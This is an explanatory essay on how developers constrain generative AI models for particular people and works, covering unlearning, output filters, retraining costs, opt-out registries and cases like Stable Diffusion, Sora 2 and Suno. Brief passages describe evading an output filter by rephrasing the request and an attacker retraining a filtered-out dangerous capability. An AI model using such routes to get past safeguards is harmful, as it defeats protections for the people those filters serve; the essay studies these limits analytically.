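# Why narrow constraints on AI models usually arrive after pretraining, and where developers should put them

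## Narrow constraints, and the difference between removing data and suppressing outputs

Generative AI models learn from very large collections of text and images. Developers gather much of this material from the public internet, so it includes song lyrics, newspaper articles, photographs of private people and claims about them. A trained model can reproduce some of it closely. People who find their own work or likeness in a model's outputs may ask the developer for a narrow constraint, which is a rule that covers one identifiable work, person, artist or character. Rules about a whole domain, such as a ban on help with building weapons, raise different technical problems.

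Suppose a songwriter learns that a chatbot recites her lyrics on request and that an image model draws her face when a user types her name. She asks the company behind both models to stop each behavior. Her two requests pose different problems. Her lyrics are fixed strings of words, which a computer can search for in the training data and in the chatbot's answers. Her face is a pattern the image model learned from many photographs, and no single file contains it. Companies do receive requests like the one about her face. When OpenAI relaxed its rules for image generation in GPT-4o, it let public figures opt out instead of imposing blanket restrictions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*.

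### Where a developer can place a constraint

Developers can add a constraint at several points between the raw data and the user's screen. The earliest is data selection, where they decide which documents and images the model will train on. The tools for this can be blunt. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering for language models, compares two filters. One rejects any document with two or more terms from a blocklist, while a gentler one sends the blocklist's hits to a second model for review. The songwriter's blocklist might contain her song titles and a few distinctive lines.

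The next stage is pretraining, a long and expensive run in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text, or to turn noise into a picture. The run adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A developer can constrain this stage with training methods that limit how much the model learns from any single item. Fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training on chosen examples, can teach the chatbot to decline when a user asks for the lyrics.

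Unlearning changes the finished model's parameters so that the model behaves as if it had never learned the given material. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs the usual training step backwards on the lyrics, so each update makes the model less likely to produce them.

Filters sit outside the model and don't change its parameters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes several used in sequence. A language model checks the user's request against policy before the image model receives it, a monitor checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and the same monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes how, for an older image model, ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts and removed the names of public figures.

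Developers can use all of these at once. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes defence-in-depth, in which developers place safeguards at the training, deployment and monitoring stages so that if one fails, others can still work. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 also mentions filtering that reduces personal information in the training data. But such general filtering does little for the songwriter. To leave out her songs and photographs, the developer would have needed her name before training began.

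### The argument for fixing the finished model

This problem of timing is where the usual case for present practice starts. The case has four premises:

1. Most complaints about particular people and works come after release.
2. Retraining the model at that point costs more than one complaint can justify.
3. Developers therefore fix the finished model, with filters, fine-tuning or unlearning.
4. Removing the data before training would have held better.

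The resulting default is to leave the training as it was and repair the model afterwards. Whether this is sound depends largely on the fourth premise. If the premise is true, repair is a compromise that developers make because of timing and money, and earlier warning or cheaper retraining should change what they do. If it is false for narrow targets, developers would have reason to repair the finished model even if retraining were free.

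Some evidence on the third premise comes from a July 2025 meeting of academic researchers and data protection regulators, held by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) reports the group's view that developers did not yet routinely retrain models or edit their parameters to make them unlearn something, and that most relied on filters. This is the view of a handful of experts (the summary names four), not a survey of companies. It is consistent with OpenAI's description of ChatGPT Images 2.5, which includes data filtering and several layers of blocking but no unlearning.

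The fourth premise also has some support, though the evidence concerns a different kind of target. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) considers an attacker who has a model's parameters and trains a dangerous ability back in. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the ability took 13 times as much training text after the strictest data filter, which deleted individual words and word fragments from the training set, as it did after unlearning. That experiment involved a broad field of knowledge and a determined attacker, whereas the songwriter's case involves a few dozen songs, and most people who ask a chatbot for them are presumably fans.

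### Removal and suppression

Researchers have used the word "unlearning" for two different goals. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the "targeted removal of the effect of training data from the trained model" from the "targeted suppression of content in a generative-AI model's outputs". The conference version (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the position paper track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

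Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define removal mathematically. Let D be the whole training set and F the forget set, the part whose influence must be removed. Here, F is every file that contains the songwriter's lyrics. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the files, so the same data can yield somewhat different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. A procedure removes F exactly if the models it returns have the same distribution as models trained from scratch on D without F.

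Developers of large models can rarely achieve exact equality, so most researchers accept a distance between the two distributions that stays below some tolerance. One popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of data protection. For every set E of possible models, it requires that

Pr[unlearned model ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ E] + δ

and that the same inequality hold with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

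Bogen and colleagues define suppression only in words, but it is easy to state in the same style. Let S be the set of outputs to avoid, say every answer that contains twenty consecutive words of her lyrics. Suppression asks that, for every prompt x in some range that matters,

Pr[output ∈ S given x] ≤ α

where α is a small number. Neither D nor F appears in this condition. The company may have trained on her entire catalogue and still satisfy it.

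Someone also has to choose S, α and the range of prompts, and the training data do not determine any of them. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a request to "forget Stephen King", which could mean forgetting facts about his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations.

Read literally, both of the songwriter's requests are for suppression, because she wants the chatbot to stop reciting her songs and the image model to stop drawing her. Bogen and colleagues suspect that this is common, and that in many cases the interested parties care mainly about outputs. But if she objected to the company using her songs without permission, stopping the chatbot from reciting them would not address her objection. Suppression can even conflict with removal, because a filter has to recognise what it blocks, and the company may have to store photographs of her to block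 images of her face.

Researchers disagree about whether suppression counts as unlearning. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term for removal, arguing that a paper misleads its readers if it promises deletion but tests only whether the model withholds the information. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for language models, uses the term for both, sorts methods by whether they aim at removal or suppression, and treats suppression as the more pragmatic choice. The disagreement is partly about wording, but it matters in practice to anyone in the songwriter's position, because a company that says it has "unlearned" her lyrics could mean that it removed them or only that it suppressed them.

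### Retraining as the reference standard

A developer can't delete a lyric from a trained model the way an administrator deletes a record from a database, because the model doesn't store each text in its own place. Training on a lyric slightly changes a great many parameters, other texts change the same parameters, and nobody can tell afterwards which part of a parameter's value came from which text. The developer can instead delete the lyric from the dataset and train a new model. Data that never entered the training run cannot have affected the result, so researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" of unlearning. They seldom propose that a company retrain for each request. They use the retrained model as a benchmark for methods that need less compute, and judge those methods by how closely their results resemble it.

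By this standard, refusing to answer can be a failure. Suppose F contains only the songwriter's lyric sheets, but reviews and fan pages outside F quote her best-known chorus. A model retrained without F may still complete the chorus, and Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly unlearned model should then do so too. A model that refuses every question about her departs from that standard.

The same logic applies to skills. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces from another company's model without authorisation, and later has to make it unlearn them. If the traces improved the model's general mathematical ability, true removal has to reduce that ability to the level of a model retrained without them. A method that keeps the improvement may be useful, but it has not removed the influence of the data. One songwriter's catalogue presumably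 adds very little to a chatbot's general ability, so removing its influence should reduce that ability very little.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) raises a more technical objection. Developers now train models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the result of later unlearning. The paper proves this for a simple case, linear regression with spare parameters. Two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders, then unlearn the same items by gradient ascent. After enough steps, the average squared gap between their predictions grows at least in proportion to (1 + ρ)^(2t), where t is the number of unlearning steps and ρ is a positive constant. The two models therefore cannot both stay close to the same model retrained without those items.

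Yu and colleagues confirmed this in experiments on language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied identical unlearning. The drop in the models' scores on a school mathematics test varied by more than 20% depending only on the order, and forgetting was slowest when the model had learned the material last.

The result covers only methods that use the forget set alone. It also concerns material introduced during fine-tuning, whereas song lyrics would mostly enter during pretraining. Even so, it counts against any general claim that a given method matches retraining, because a method that comes close on one model may not do so on another trained on exactly the same data.

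Another objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model just for comparison. Yoon and colleagues concede that this is too expensive but keep the definition. They recommend that researchers use the best available substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before F entered the training, and state what it substitutes for.

### Five mismatches between goals and methods

Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what its methods can do. To illustrate all five, suppose a training set contains the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", and Susan wants the number gone.

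Output suppression is not a substitute for removing training data. A filter that blocks the string 555-123-4567 stops the model from displaying it, but any effect that training on it had on the parameters remains. A user who asks for the digits as words, or in reverse order, may get past the filter. If a rule requires the developer to delete the record from the training data, even a perfect filter does not comply. Other rules may require less, and Bogen and colleagues stress that whether a filter is enough depends on the details of each rule.

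Removing training data does not guarantee that a model stops producing the corresponding output. If the developer deletes every record of Susan's phone number and retrains, the new model can still produce it, because it has learned from thousands of other phone numbers and from numbers in general. Bogen and colleagues explain this by distinguishing observed information, which the training data contain literally, from latent information, which a model can derive from patterns in the data. Deletion removes only observed information. If one document places Carlos at Susan's house on Thursday and another places Susan's house in Philadelphia, a model can work out where Carlos will be, although no document states it.

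A model that picked ten digits at random would produce Susan's number about once in ten billion tries, and the user would have no way of knowing it was hers. The risk is greater if the remaining data contain a pattern from which the model could infer the number, or a copy that the developer overlooked.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether deleting longer texts from the training data stops a model from reproducing them. They trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) whose second half a model could supply exactly when given the first. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages when only exact matches had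 been deleted, and about 1% when partial matches had been deleted as well. Most of the passages it could still complete had near-copies or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, or followed a predictable pattern such as counting.

These models are small by current standards, but the result suggests that for text, the gap between removal and suppression depends largely on how thoroughly the developer deletes the data. Thorough deletion should protect the songwriter's lyrics fairly well, since no model will produce a whole verse by chance. It should protect her face less well, because an image model can assemble a likeness from the remaining images. CommonCanvas's developers trained it only on Creative Commons images, for example, and it can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse. The premise that removal would have held better therefore combines at least two claims, one about her lyrics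 and one about her face, and the claim about her lyrics looks stronger.

Researchers usually test unlearning by prompting a model and checking its output, but that output depends on the prompt as well as on the model's parameters. If a user pastes Susan's email signature into the chat and asks for her number, a model that never trained on it will repeat it. Bogen and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a user supplies a person's address and demographic details, and the model infers that person's health from what it learned about similar people. Retraining without that person's records would not prevent the inference, though filters might catch some outputs that reveal it.

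A model is also distinct from the ways people use its outputs. A courier and a stalker can both use the same correct phone number. Unlearning can at most change whether the model produces the number. Whether developers remove the data or suppress the output makes no difference to what someone does with the number after getting it.

The last mismatch is that unlearning can have unintended consequences. Training a model to avoid Susan's phone number may make it unreliable about other numbers with the same area code, and deleting one set of facts from the training data can change the model's answers about seemingly unrelated facts. Gray and Smith heard researchers describe the same problem on a larger scale, where a model made to forget dangerous facts about bioweapons may get worse at science, or even at writing essays.

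Broader targets carry a greater risk of collateral damage. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could stop an image model from drawing Spiderman by deleting all training data to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form. This would probably work, but it would ruin the model for many other uses. The songwriter's request is far narrower, but a filter that refuses every prompt containing her name would also block a newspaper from making a caricature of her, and anyone from making a portrait of another person with the same name.

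## Why complaints about people, artists and works come after release

The usual case for repairing finished models rests on the premise that most complaints about particular people and works come after release. The best-known ones did. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist who paints fantasy landscapes, objected to the image model Stable Diffusion within weeks of its release in August 2022. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who holds no public office, complained in 2025 that ChatGPT had described him as a murderer. But a handful of news stories can't show how most complaints arise, and some late complaints might have come earlier if the developer had asked. The timing matters because a developer who hears of an objection before training can still leave the data out.

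### How people find out

People usually discover the problem through a model's outputs. Rutkowski searched online for his own name to check whether a piece he had worked on was out, and found pictures that carried his name but were not his, according to MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022). Holmen typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" into ChatGPT, which answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. The crimes were invented, but the answer had his home town and the number of his sons right, as noyb's *Complaint* (2025) points out. noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, filed the complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority.

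Holmen could not have complained before release, because the claim did not exist until the model generated it (and there may have been no document behind it for OpenAI to delete). The songwriter at least knows her lyrics are online and can guess that someone has copied them into a training set, but she will struggle to confirm it, because many developers don't publish their training data. Sometimes a developer doesn't know what was in the data either. Early versions of Stable Diffusion interpreted prompts with CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained, and Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said that the data behind CLIP was unknown, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

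Artists can struggle to find their work in training data even when the data is public. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on images from LAION-5B, a public dataset compiled by a German non-profit. *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*, by the start-up Spawning, explains that the dataset contains web addresses rather than pictures, so nobody can see what is in it without following the links. Spawning built a search engine for the dataset, called Have I Been Trained, which launched in September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion. Around the same time, the technologist Andy Baio examined 12 million of the model's 600 million training images and found that a large share came from third-party sites such as Pinterest. An artist who searched the dataset only for her own website would have missed copies of her work on those sites.

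Even an artist who knew his work was in the data could not have known how people would use it. Lexica, a website that tracked more than 10 million Stable Diffusion images and prompts, counted about 93,000 uses of Rutkowski's name, compared with around 2,000 or fewer each for Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci. In hindsight, MIT Technology Review attributed this partly to the many high-quality illustrations he had put online. He had also added English descriptions for people with visual impairments, which helped models connect his pictures with words. In Creative Bloq's *It's terrifying*, Rutkowski said his popularity was "still a mystery".

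The one advance clue was that an earlier image generator, Disco Diffusion, had offered Rutkowski's name as an example prompt. But a developer who searched prolific artists with well-labelled portfolios for the next one whose name would become a popular prompt would presumably have found thousands of candidates, almost all of them wrong.

Some works are also released, and some people become famous, only after the developer has collected its training data. If the songwriter releases an album after that point, the training set has no copy to remove and the model can't have memorised it. Her complaint will concern material that reaches the model later, for instance when the chatbot finds her new lyrics through a web search or a user uploads her latest photograph. If someone becomes famous after training, ordinary photographs of her may already be in the data, but she had little reason to object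 to them before she was famous.

### Six cases and the stage of each response

In two of the more recent cases, the complaint arose from a product's default settings. OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator, in September 2025. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in a University of Miami law review, recounts that users could control the use of their own likeness, but OpenAI allowed depictions of dead celebrities. Users made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and his youngest child contacted the company on behalf of the estate. OpenAI then paused depictions of him while it strengthened its guardrails for historical figures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI blocks Sora 2 users from using MLK Jr.'s likeness*. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) dates the joint statement by OpenAI and the estate to 16 October.

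In July 2026 Meta released Muse Image, an image generator, with a feature that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and generate pictures based on its contents. Account holders who objected had to opt out. The talent agency CAA protested on 8 July and asked Meta to make protection the default, and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA told its members on 9 July to opt out. Meta withdrew the feature the next day, less than a week after releasing it, as Music Business Worldwide reported.

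The table adds two cases from 2022. Carolyn Henderson, who manages her husband Steve's work as an artist, emailed Stability AI asking it to remove his art and told MIT Technology Review that nobody answered. In November the art website DeviantArt launched an image generator, DreamUp, with a default setting that included members' art in outside datasets. It reversed the setting the same day after an outcry, according to *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology* (Meyer, 2022).

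| Complainant | Release | Complaint | Response | Stage of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Rutkowski | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | September 2022, in the press | Version 2.0 (November 2022) imitated his style less well | New text encoder in the next model |
| Carolyn Henderson, for Steve Henderson | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | By mid-September 2022, by email | No answer | None |
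| DeviantArt members | DreamUp, November 2022 | Day of launch | Default reversed the same day | Data collection |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Message to OpenAI, then a complaint to the regulator on 20 March 2025 | Template reply; a later model searches the web | Next model, with no targeted fix |
| Estate of Martin Luther King Jr. | Sora 2, September 2025 | By 16 October 2025 | Depictions paused | Deployed product |
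| CAA and SAG-AFTRA | Muse Image tagging, week of 6 July 2026 | 8 and 9 July 2026 | Feature withdrawn on 10 July | Product feature |

In the Rutkowski case, Stability AI replaced the model's text encoder, which turns the words of a prompt into numbers that guide the image, and did not remove his pictures. Version 2.0 used an encoder trained on LAION's data instead of OpenAI's encoder, and afterwards the phrase "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" no longer had the effect users wanted. Mostaque said that OpenAI's data had contained many celebrities and artists, that LAION's did not, and that users who missed them could fine-tune them back in. By his account, the company had neither deleted artists' works nor deliberately restricted their names. Meyer thought it reasonable to assume that the company made the change to avoid legal action.

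Stability AI did filter sexual images out of the training data for the same release. It could do that because sexual images are a whole category, which a developer can describe without waiting for a particular person to complain.

The change in Holmen's case was incidental too. After he asked his question, OpenAI released a model that searches the web, and noyb conceded that this might make a repeat less likely. The complaint still asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and "fine-tune" its model to produce accurate results about him, but it did not ask for retraining.

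When a user tagged an Instagram account, Meta's feature took pictures from that account and gave them to Muse Image as references. Even if Meta had retrained the model without any photographs of a given actor, the feature would still have produced her likeness from those references. Any effective constraint therefore had to apply when users supplied the references, and Meta applied it by removing the feature.

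The six complaints therefore came late for different reasons. Nobody could have foreseen the false story about Holmen. But King had been famous for decades, and OpenAI had already decided that living people should control their likenesses in Sora. It could have asked the estates of prominent dead people before launch, or blocked those people until the estates agreed. Meta and DeviantArt chose opt-out defaults, which make it almost certain that some people will learn of a feature only once it is running. In these three cases, a different default would have prevented much of the dispute without the companies having to predict who would complain.

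### Complaints that leave no public trace

All six cases reached the news because somebody objected in public or told a journalist. If the songwriter's label had instead agreed with a developer before training to keep her songs out of the data, there would have been no dispute to report, and her case would not be in the table above. News stories therefore overstate the share of complaints that come late, and we can't tell from them by how much.

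Companies hold some of the missing figures. OpenAI offered artists a way to opt out of training in 2023 but would not say how many people had completed the process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dall-E 3 Is Stoking an Artist Revolt Against AI Scraping*. Common Crawl (2025), a foundation that maintains an open archive of web pages, published every legal opt-out request it had received, though it has since marked the announcement as obsolete.

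The cases are also skewed towards developers who are open about their data. Mat Dryhurst, a co-founder of Spawning, suggested in VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt-out requests for Stable Diffusion 3* that Stability AI and LAION may attract disproportionate scrutiny because they have been transparent. Two of the six rows concern Stable Diffusion, whose training data artists could search. A company that keeps its data secret may have used just as many works by artists who would object, but receive fewer complaints.

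Late complaints can also go unrecorded. Henderson's unanswered email is public only because she described it to a reporter, and many similar emails have presumably gone unanswered and unreported. The case histories show that some complaints, such as Holmen's, could not have come before release, but they cannot establish the word "most" in the premise.

### What developers can learn before training

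Developers can learn many other wishes in advance. Website owners most commonly state them in robots.txt, a text file that lists which parts of a site crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may visit. In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that 38.1% of about 500 publishers used the file to block OpenAI's GPTBot and 41.3% used it to block Common Crawl's crawler. About half blocked none of the 63 AI crawlers IPTC tracks, while roughly a quarter blocked more than twenty.

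Other signals were rare. Nine sites had a file for TDMRep, a protocol designed with European copyright law in mind, and two linked to a machine-readable licence under Really Simple Licensing, which publishers can use to charge crawlers for access. The count would not include licences that publishers negotiate privately.

Artists who don't opt out have not necessarily consented, however. In *Creators Need AI Opt-Out Tools They Can Actually Use*, Hingle (2026) reports that 75% of 203 professional artists surveyed wanted to block AI crawlers, yet only a fraction of artists do so, even on platforms that offer the option. Hingle blames tools that are hard to reach and use.

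A site owner who wants to opt out of AI training has to name each crawler separately. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted a proposal for a single line in robots.txt that addresses all AI training crawlers at once. Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* explains that a publisher can put "disallow" beneath that line and make exceptions, such as for a press kit. Anthropic says it is already adopting the signal, and OpenAI promises to honour it in the coming months. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to follow during that year.

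The proposal is still a draft and needs review by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet and started work on AI preferences nearly two years earlier (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, accused the companies of trying to force through a standard that nobody had reviewed. InfoCom's *Εκπαίδευση AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft's version will affect only future training, which remains permitted until a publisher changes the setting, and that both Microsoft and Google warn that opting out could make a publisher's content less visible in AI services.

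The main weakness of robots.txt for narrow constraints is that it applies to websites. The songwriter can block crawlers from her own site, but not from the lyrics sites, fan pages and reviews that quote her songs, or from photographs of her face on other people's sites. The file also covers only data collection, so it would not have helped Holmen, who complained about something the model made up.

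### The opt-outs before Stable Diffusion 3

A registry can record an opt-out for an individual work. In December 2022 Spawning announced that Stability AI would honour opt-outs made through Have I Been Trained when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. By the deadline of 3 March 2023, the opt-outs covered 80 million images. That was about 3% of the LAION images used for Stable Diffusion, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*.

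Individual artists accounted for very few of these opt-outs. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that people opted out a little over 40,000 works through the search engine, about one in 2,000 of the total. The other 79 million or more came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightsholders such as Shutterstock. Some of the platforms excluded images by default, so the figures reflect those defaults as much as what artists wanted.

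The small individual share may partly reflect the effort involved. Artists had to mark their images one at a time, Spawning reviewed each claim by hand, and its tool for removing all of one artist's images was not ready by the deadline. AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It’s not enough* called opt-outs ineffective for governing AI and accused developers of pushing their costs onto others. Some artists also objected to having to register with a website and hand over more data to leave a dataset they had never agreed to join.

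It is hard to tell what the opt-outs achieved. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, the documentation for one version of the model, describes the training set as 1 billion images, made up of synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". An artist can't tell from this whether Stability AI left her picture out. Even if it did, copies on other websites may have stayed in. And if Stability AI removed all of her pictures, users could still supply copies of them. The Decoder noted at the time that new tools made it increasingly easy to adapt Stable Diffusion with a user's own images.

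The registry's current status is uncertain. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a profile in a catalogue of data-licensing projects, describes the public site as under maintenance and the project as in transition. It also notes that the registry works only if developers choose to honour it.

### Proposals for a public registry

European copyright law gives opt-outs more force than a voluntary registry can. It lets developers train on online works unless the rightsholder has opted out in a machine-readable form. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, the European Commission paid for a study of a public registry of such opt-outs, and the study found existing methods fragmented and often ineffective. It recommended digital fingerprints, short codes that software calculates from the content of a file. Near-identical copies of a picture get matching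 fingerprints even if their file names or formats differ, so a developer could find copies on websites the artist has never heard of.

Fingerprints should work for the songwriter's lyric sheets and album covers. They would not help with her face or Rutkowski's style, because each new photograph of her, or new painting in his style by someone else, is a different file with a different fingerprint.

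Publishers also have reservations about the plan. Their trade association, STM, warned in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that a registry would be expensive and would not settle whether AI companies comply. The Commission has not committed to the plan. In October 2026 it was consulting on a central registry and standard opt-out protocols, among other options, according to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026). The British government shelved its opt-out plan after respondents to a consultation said that individual creators could not realistically opt out for every copy of their work on every platform.

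### Complaints about the previous model

A developer also learns from its last release. Rutkowski's objections reached the press about two months before Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out, and the opt-outs for version 3 came from people who had seen what earlier versions could do. The first premise is therefore more accurate as a claim about a particular model. Many complaints come after the release of the model that provoked them, but a developer that records them can, at least in principle, apply them to the next training run.

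The developer may have longer to do this than it seems. According to Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION*, developers who check for opt-outs at all have usually done so when collecting the data. But training sometimes begins months or years later, and Spawning argues that developers should check again when it does. A complaint that arrives between collection and training would then still count.

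If the developer waits for the next model, the songwriter's lyrics and likeness remain available from the current one until it is replaced, and for longer if people have their own copies. Stability AI had released the first Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, so users who wanted imitations of Rutkowski could keep running the old version whatever the company changed in the new one.

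## What retraining costs for one complaint and for many

A songwriter who doesn't want to wait for the next model could ask the developer to retrain the current one without her lyrics. The second premise of the usual case is that one complaint can't justify the cost. Bogen and colleagues call retraining "often prohibitively" expensive for today's largest models, and add that it wastes earlier work because the developer has to discard everything the old model learned from data nobody objected to. But the cost per complaint falls when one training run handles many complaints, and developers train some new models anyway.

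### The price of a single run

Researchers estimate the computation that a training run needs with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data and C is the number of arithmetic operations. Predicting a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

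For a text model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations. If each GPU, the type of chip developers use for training, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs roughly $9 million.

The speed and price in this illustration are assumptions, but they are close to what developers have reported. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also assumed $2 an hour in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and estimated that training the model cost $5.6 million for 2.8 million GPU-hours. Meta's model card for Llama 3 (2024) lists 6.4 million GPU-hours for a model with 70 billion parameters and slightly more than 15 trillion tokens. At $2 an hour that would be about $13 million, so the $9 million estimate somewhat overstates how efficiently the chips work.

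The largest models cost far more to train, about $700 million for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations on the same assumptions. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. The paper counted electricity and wear on the chips instead of a rental price, so the comparison is loose, but $700 million is at least the right order of magnitude.

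Image models can be much cheaper to retrain. The model card for the first Stable Diffusion lists 150,000 GPU-hours on an older chip, which would cost $300,000 at $2 an hour. That is a lot to spend on one artist's request, but a company could conceivably pay it, whereas it would not spend $700 million to remove a few dozen songs from a chatbot.

### Costs beyond the main run

Developers fine-tune the base model that pretraining produces, so if they pretrain a new one, they have to repeat the fine-tuning. For DeepSeek-V3, this would have added little to the cost, since fine-tuning took less than 0.2% of the GPU-hours. The share has since grown. DeepSeek's paper on a later model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), puts the computation after pretraining at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, which would add at least $900,000 to the $9 million run.

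The developer then has to test the new model again from scratch, because training involves chance and the new model may fail where the old one didn't. Prompts that customers had refined for months may also give different answers. And many developers sell several sizes of a model, so each size that trained on the lyrics would need its own retraining run.

Retraining also takes time. The $9 million run would last about 18 days on 10,000 GPUs. The $700 million run would occupy 100,000 GPUs for nearly five months, during which the developer could not use them for its next model.

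But some of the original costs don't recur. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes the research and smaller experiments that came before the main run. A developer that retrains the same model on nearly the same data already knows which settings work, so it should need few new experiments.

### Sharing a run among many requests

A developer doesn't have to retrain for each complaint separately. It can save up requests and remove all the material in one run, an option that experts discussed at the meeting Gray and Smith summarised. The cost of each request is then

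cost per request = R / n + h

where R is the cost of the run, n is the number of requests and h is the cost of handling one of them, which includes checking the claim and finding the copies. The table shows the first part, R / n, for the two runs above.

| Requests sharing the run | $9 million run | $700 million run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 million | $700 million |
| 1,000 | $9,000 | $700,000 |
| 100,000 | $90 | $7,000 |

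A developer could plausibly receive thousands of requests. Before Stable Diffusion 3, people used Spawning's search engine to opt out a little over 40,000 works. If one $9 million retraining run had covered them all, it would have cost a little over $200 per work. At that price, h may matter more than R / n, and batching does little to reduce h if staff have to review every claim by hand.

Batching doesn't cap the total cost either. Bogen and colleagues point out that requests keep arriving, so a developer might still have to retrain the same model many times. The developer can limit the number of runs only by making people wait longer.

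Removing a large batch also risks the collateral damage that Gray and Smith describe. This is a serious concern for a developer that has to drop every newspaper or most commercial music, but less so for narrow constraints on text. Suppose 1,000 songwriters each ask a developer to remove 40 songs of about 400 tokens. The lyrics would total 16 million tokens, or about one millionth of a training set of 15 trillion. Even if every song appeared a thousand times, the developer would remove only about 0.1% of the data. The model might lose some skill at writing lyrics, but a general decline seems unlikely.

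### Waiting for the next base model

If the developer was already going to train a new base model, leaving out the songwriter's lyrics adds only the cost of finding them. She has to wait, though, until that model is ready.

How long she waits depends on how often the developer pretrains from scratch, which version numbers don't reliably show. A company can give a new version number to a model trained from scratch or to an old base model with further training. Only training from scratch lets the company leave out data that the old base learned from.

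DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, then trained the same base further to build V3.1, released in August 2025, and V3.2, released that December. Any lyrics in V3's training data could therefore still influence the model DeepSeek released almost a year later. Meta, by contrast, pretrained a new base for Llama 4, which came out in April 2025, twelve months after Llama 3.

Two developers are too few to establish a typical interval, and many others don't disclose which of their releases have a new base model, but a year is a useful working figure. If a new run starts every twelve months and requests arrive evenly, the average wait for the next run is six months, and training, fine-tuning and tests add to that. A songwriter who sends a request just after the developer has finalized its dataset may wait well over a year.

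The wait could get longer. One expert at the meeting Gray and Smith summarised expected new releases to become rarer as model families mature and developers update an existing base more often than they replace it. Developers could shorten the wait by organising training so that they need to repeat only part of a run.

### How Suno replaced its models

Complaints have already led one developer, Suno, to agree to replace its models. Suno generates songs from text prompts, and it had trained its earlier models on tens of millions of recordings. In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued it for copyright infringement. Warner settled in November 2025. Under the deal, Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and then deprecate the existing ones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*.

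Suno launched the new models, called v6, on 9 September 2026. Jack Brody, its chief product officer, said the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data, with nothing from Universal or Sony (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, 2026). The data included music that Warner had selected and licensed. In *Introducing v6*, Shulman (2026) confirmed that Suno would retire all its previous models. Replacing the models took about ten months from the settlement.

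By launch day Suno had also begun adding music from BMG, another partner. Developers can often add material to a finished model by training it further, but Suno trained a new model from scratch to leave out Universal's and Sony's recordings.

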